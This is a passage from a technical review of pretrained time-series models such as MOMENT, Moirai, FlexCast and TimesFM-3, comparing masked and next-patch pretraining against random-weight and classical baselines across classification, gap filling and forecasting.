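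Pretraining may still help even where the measured gain is not significant. The interval for MOMENT-Small includes both a loss of 1 point and a gain of 5. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim found a clearly significant gain when they pooled all 183 comparisons, but that test counts the same datasets up to seven times.

MOMENT-Large gained 2.59 points from pretraining with the linear classifiers and 0.93 with the nonlinear ones. This does not support the possible defence that its pretrained weights hold information in a form that linear classifiers cannot use, as He and colleagues found for masked image encoders. The two Mantis models showed the opposite pattern, with gains of about 1.3 points with the linear classifiers and 3.9 with the nonlinear ones.

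The study also included ROCKET, which needs no pretraining. ROCKET slides thousands of random filters along a series, keeps a few summary numbers from each filter's output and trains a linear classifier on them. On the 24 datasets that every method could process, ROCKET averaged 75.4%. Mantis, the best pretrained model, averaged 73.1%, and the three MOMENT models averaged 69.8% to 70.3%.

Differences other than random versus pretrained features could also contribute to ROCKET's lead. Its filters can combine channels, which MOMENT cannot do, and it uses its own classifier, whereas the pretrained models' scores are averages over four classifiers. Still, for someone choosing a method, ROCKET is simpler and more accurate on average in this comparison.

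The result applies to classification with frozen encoders, not to fine-tuning, forecasting, filling gaps or detecting anomalies. MOMENT is the only model family in the comparison that was pretrained purely by masked prediction.

### Brain, heart and movement signals

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table shows results for MOMENT-Large.

| Dataset | Recording | Random | Pretrained | Gain in points |
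|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenWorms | Movement of worms | 51.4% | 68.7% | 17.3 |
| DuckDuckGeese | Bird calls | 31.2% | 47.5% | 16.3 |
| RacketSports | Smartwatch on a player's wrist | 68.8% | 80.8% | 12.0 |
| Epilepsy | Movement sensor on the wrist | 92.8% | 99.3% | 6.5 |
| Heartbeat | Heart sounds | 67.2% | 72.2% | 5.0 |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | Electrical activity of the brain | 83.0% | 81.7% | −1.3 |
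| FingerMovements | Electrical activity of the brain | 56.7% | 54.7% | −2.0 |
| AtrialFibrillation | Electrocardiogram | 38.7% | 18.3% | −20.4 |
| HandMovementDirection | Magnetic activity of the brain | 52.2% | 30.4% | −21.8 |

All three MOMENT models lost between 18 and 25 points on the last two datasets. AtrialFibrillation has only 15 test recordings, so a single recording changes accuracy by almost 7 points. HandMovementDirection is larger, so the loss there is harder to dismiss. The pretrained encoder did little better than guessing among four directions, while the random encoders were correct about half the time.

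These two datasets explain why MOMENT-Small's gain is not significant, although it won on 21 of 26 datasets, as many as NuTime. Without them, MOMENT-Large's average gain would be 3.7 points instead of 1.8. Without the two largest gains as well, it would be 2.5.

Pretraining helped most consistently on wrist movement, improving MOMENT-Large by 0.7 to 12 points on all five wrist-sensor datasets. The evidence for medical signals is weaker. On Heartbeat, where about 72% of the recordings are abnormal, the pretrained encoder scored no better than always answering "abnormal". Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim also cite a 2026 study of four brain-recording benchmarks, in which pretrained and randomly initialized versions of Mantis performed about equally well.

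MOMENT was pretrained on a broad mixture of data, while Google's LSM-2 was pretrained on nearly 40 million hours of data from wearables alone. Pretraining on data similar to the target data should help, but it does not guarantee a good frozen encoder. LSM-2's predecessor, for example, needed fine-tuning to beat a network trained on labeled data without pretraining. Developers of wearable models should therefore report both frozen and fine-tuned results, along with a comparison against random weights.

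### MOMENT on gaps, anomalies and single-channel series

Filling gaps is the task closest to MOMENT's training. Goswami and colleagues hid between 12.5% and 50% of each series, in runs of eight readings, and compared squared errors.

| Dataset | Time between readings | Straight line | MOMENT, no further training | MOMENT, output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity transformer) | 1 hour | 0.775 | 0.402 | 0.139 |
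| ETTh2 (electricity transformer) | 1 hour | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.061 |
| Electricity use | 1 hour | 0.737 | 0.250 | 0.094 |
| ETTm1 (electricity transformer) | 15 minutes | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ETTm2 (electricity transformer) | 15 minutes | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| Weather | 10 minutes | 0.065 | 0.082 | 0.035 |

Without further training, MOMENT did better than the straight line on the three hourly datasets and worse on the other three. Eight hourly readings span a third of a day, long enough for electricity demand to rise and fall. Eight readings taken every 10 or 15 minutes span two hours at most, and a straight line follows most curves well over such a short time. Retraining only the output layer on each dataset made MOMENT better than the line on all six.

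MOMENT can be used to detect anomalies by having it reconstruct a series. Readings that differ greatly from the reconstruction are flagged. On 44 series, MOMENT's average F1 score was 0.585 without further training and 0.628 with a retrained output layer. A nearest-neighbour method scored lower, at 0.554, but did slightly better than MOMENT on a second accuracy measure.

MOMENT's frozen representations also did fairly well on 91 single-channel classification datasets, averaging 79.4% accuracy. Dynamic time warping, a classical method that stretches series to align them before comparison, scored 76.4%. TS2Vec, a contrastive encoder trained separately on each dataset, scored 85.1%.

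MOMENT's pretraining data included the training portions, but not the test portions, of datasets from the archive used for this test. The encoder was still trained on series of the same kind, so its accuracy on a new type of series could be lower.

### Forecasting as a gap at the end

A forecast is a masked prediction in which the gap comes at the end of the series. With patches of 16 readings, a program can forecast 96 readings by adding six mask tokens after the last visible patch and having the network fill them in. The set of hidden positions $M$ in the training objective is then the last six positions.

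A gap at the end is harder to fill than one of equal length in the middle, because it has visible readings on only one side. Take a random walk, in which each reading equals the previous one plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Even a perfect predictor has an expected squared error of

$$k\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ at the end,} \qquad \frac{k\,(L+1-k)}{L+1}\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ in the middle,}$$

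for the $k$-th reading of a gap of length $L$. For a gap of 11 readings, the error averages $6\sigma^2$ at the end and $2.2\sigma^2$ in the middle. The difference is greatest at the last reading, where the errors are $11\sigma^2$ and $0.9\sigma^2$. A model that fills interior gaps well may therefore still forecast poorly.

MOMENT's training on short, scattered gaps does not prepare it well for long forecasts. To make them, Goswami and colleagues replaced its output layer with one that computes the whole forecast from all 64 patch vectors, and trained only that layer. In MOMENT-Large, the new layer has about 6.3 million weights for a 96-step forecast, so part of the forecast's accuracy may come from the layer rather than the encoder.

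With this layer, MOMENT beat most of the methods it was compared with, but not PatchTST, which was trained separately on each dataset. PatchTST had the lower squared error for 96-step forecasts on all seven datasets reported at that length, for example 0.360 against 0.391 on road traffic. On weekly flu cases, MOMENT's error for 24-step forecasts was 2.73, about twice PatchTST's 1.32 and also higher than a simple linear model's 2.22.

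MOMENT performed worst on short forecasts. Goswami and colleagues fine-tuned it to forecast one dataset and then tested it on another without further training. On monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, it had a percentage error of 15.8. Theta, a classical method from 2000, had an error of 13.2, and repeating the last value gave 15.2.

### From masked encoders to next-patch prediction

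Salesforce's Moirai forecasts directly with mask tokens. Each training example has a visible context and a masked forecast window, with the length of each chosen at random. Two later versions switched to next-patch prediction, in which the network predicts each patch from the patches before it.

To isolate the effect of the objective, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MOIRAI-MOE*, trained the small Moirai model once with masked prediction and once with next-patch prediction. They measured forecasting error on 29 datasets, relative to that of a rule that repeats the values from one season earlier. The error was 0.78 with masked prediction and 0.75 with next-patch prediction. The next-patch model needed 50,000 training steps to match the masked model at 100,000.

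As with next-token prediction in text, next-patch prediction trains faster because its loss covers nearly every patch instead of only the hidden ones. Each of its predictions also uses a context of a different length, whereas the masked model makes all its predictions for a series from the same context.

Another change in the same paper helped more. The original Moirai has separate input and output layers for different sampling rates. Hourly and daily series can have similar shapes, so Liu and colleagues argue that the sampling rate is a poor guide to which weights to use. Moirai-MoE instead has a single set of input and output layers and passes each patch through two of 32 small networks, called experts, chosen according to the patch's representation. This reduced the error from 0.75 to 0.65. Part of the gain may come from extra capacity, since the new model has 117 million weights instead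 of 14 million, although it uses only 11 million for any one patch.

*Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) adds further changes one after another and reports the error after each, again relative to the seasonal rule, on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks.

| Change, added to the ones above | Error |
|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0, masked encoder | 0.946 |
| Next-patch prediction | 0.929 |
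| New pretraining data | 0.850 |
| Quantile loss | 0.744 |
| Forecasts fed back as several quantiles | 0.736 |
| Half of the input patches hidden at random | 0.772 |
| Several patches predicted at once | 0.739 |
| Larger output layer | 0.728 |

In the table, the switch to next-patch prediction accounts for 8% of the total reduction, the new data for 36% and the quantile loss for 49%. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that most of the improvement comes from next-patch prediction and the way forecasts are fed back. The shares could differ if the changes were made in another order, but the switch to next-patch prediction would have to matter much more to justify that claim.

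The quantile loss addresses the averaging problem of squared error. For a quantile $q$ between 0 and 1, a true value $y$ and a forecast $\hat{y}$, it is

$$\ell_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y} \\ (1-q)\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y} \end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.9$, the loss penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The expected loss is lowest when the forecast is the value that the true reading stays below 90% of the time. For the heart rate that is equally likely to be 60 or 140, the forecast is 60 for $q = 0.1$ and 140 for $q = 0.9$, instead of the average of 100. The loss works equally well with masked prediction, so the largest gain in the table is not evidence against masking.

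In Moirai 2.0, hiding input patches at random raised the error from 0.736 to 0.772. Liu and colleagues kept the masking because the error fell again once the model predicted several patches at once. They do not report results for multi-patch prediction without masking, so the benefit of masking remains unproven. The error also rose slightly with model size, from 0.728 at 11 million parameters to 0.732 at 87 million and 0.743 at 305 million.

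### Masked forecasting in FlexCast

Other researchers have returned to masking but changed the shape of the masks. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) introduces PatchTST-FM, a plain transformer that learns to forecast by filling unbroken runs of hidden patches. *FlexCast* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) hides a single run covering 10% to 30% of each training series. The run can start anywhere, so the network is trained both to forecast and to fill interior gaps. At inference, the network fills the whole forecast in one pass.

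The table shows squared errors averaged over forecasts of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. None of the models was trained on these datasets. The models in the first four columns were trained on the same collection, while PatchTST-FM was trained on a larger one.

| Dataset | FlexCast, 131M | Moirai, 311M | Time-MoE, 453M | Chronos, 200M | PatchTST-FM, 260M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.407 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.409 | 0.424 |
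| ETTh2 | 0.328 | 0.349 | 0.361 | 0.355 | 0.371 |
| ETTm1 | 0.343 | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.390 | 0.335 |
| ETTm2 | 0.244 | 0.277 | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.258 |
| Weather | 0.240 | 0.263 | 0.249 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Global temperature | 0.283 | 0.292 | 0.284 | 0.322 | 0.270 |

FlexCast beat the other models trained on the same data on five of the six datasets, with fewer parameters. Those models included Time-MoE and Chronos, which forecast step by step, so masked prediction can compete with next-step methods when the masks suit the task. Unlike Moirai 2.0, FlexCast also improved with size. Its average error fell from 0.360 at 15 million parameters to 0.308 at 131 million.

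Shen and colleagues then varied the training masks. Masking one continuous stretch at a random position worked better than always masking the end of the series, even though every test gap was at the end. Masking several shorter stretches scattered through the series worked less well than masking one long stretch. Varying the length of the visible context helped more than varying the length of the forecast.

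A next-patch version of FlexCast did worse than masking the end of the series on every dataset. The Moirai-MoE experiment used a different version of next-patch prediction, which may be why the two results seem to conflict. FlexCast's version computes the loss on only the last 10% to 30% of the series, so it loses the main advantage of next-patch prediction, which is learning from nearly every patch. The experiment suggests that predicting in order has no benefit of its own, but it doesn't show that masking uses the training data as well as next-patch prediction that learns from nearly every patch.

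The same trained FlexCast model can also forecast in blocks, feeding each block back as input for the next. This usually increased the error, because mistakes in early blocks affected later ones. Filling the patches with the narrowest predicted ranges first made little difference overall, though it cut the error by 4.7% for the longest forecasts on ETTh2.

Masked models for other tasks have grown too. Shen and colleagues trained TimesBERT on 260 billion readings, hiding 25% of patches at random. The model did well at classification, filling in missing values and detecting anomalies. The random-weights study did not include TimesBERT, so it is unclear how much of that performance comes from pretraining.

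### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

Google's TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, combines masking with one-directional attention. Jain and Sen announced it in August 2026 in *TimesFM-3*, reporting that it forecasts several variables together in a single pass and clearly outperformed other models on major benchmarks. Each patch can use only earlier patches along the time axis, but training with runs of masked patches lets the model fill in the whole forecast at once. Other layers connect the channels, which MOMENT and Moirai 2.0 process separately.

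Benchmark results for pretrained time-series models are hard to interpret because the models may have trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 time-series models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any of the models' training data.

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, such as seasonal cycles, a sudden shift in level and growth that levels off. They chose most of their methods before producing any forecasts. Each model received between 24 and 200 readings and forecast the next 12.

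TimesFM-3 was the most reliable method, though often not the most accurate. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and series length, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one case. The worst classical failures were on series with only two seasonal cycles, too few for the automatic methods to fit a seasonal pattern. Without those cases, the error of automatic ARIMA, which predicts from a weighted sum of past readings and errors, was at most 1.62 times the best.

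With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series generated by a seasonal ARIMA process. This is the best possible case for ARIMA, since the true process is among those it searches. The four other pretrained models in the study were less reliable than TimesFM-3, and TimesFM-3 itself was less reliable on longer forecasts. For steps 25 to 48 of a process that had levelled off, it predicted a decline that did not occur.

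The results on real data were closer. On 101 economic series recorded after the models' documented training data ended, Ebrahim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods. Pretraining seems most useful for forecasting when a series has too little data to fit a separate model.

### Baselines for a claim that pretraining helps

A pretrained time-series model should beat both a simple method and a network trained without the pretraining data. The table lists suitable comparisons for each task.

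| Task | Simple method | Network to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with a frozen encoder | ROCKET | The same network with random weights, averaged over five seeds |
| Classification after fine-tuning | ROCKET | The same network trained from scratch on the same labels |
| Filling gaps | A straight line for short gaps, the same time on the previous day for long ones | A small network trained only on that dataset |
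| Forecasting | The value one season earlier, automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing | PatchTST or a linear model trained only on that dataset |
| Detecting anomalies | Nearest neighbours | A network trained only on normal readings from the same source |

A general claim also needs many datasets. With 26, the interval for MOMENT-Large's gain is 6.6 points wide, and halving that width would take about 100 datasets. Someone with a single task needs only their own data, but should repeat the comparison over several train-test splits, keeping all records from any one person or machine in the same set. For forecasting, the safest test data were recorded after the model's pretraining data ended.
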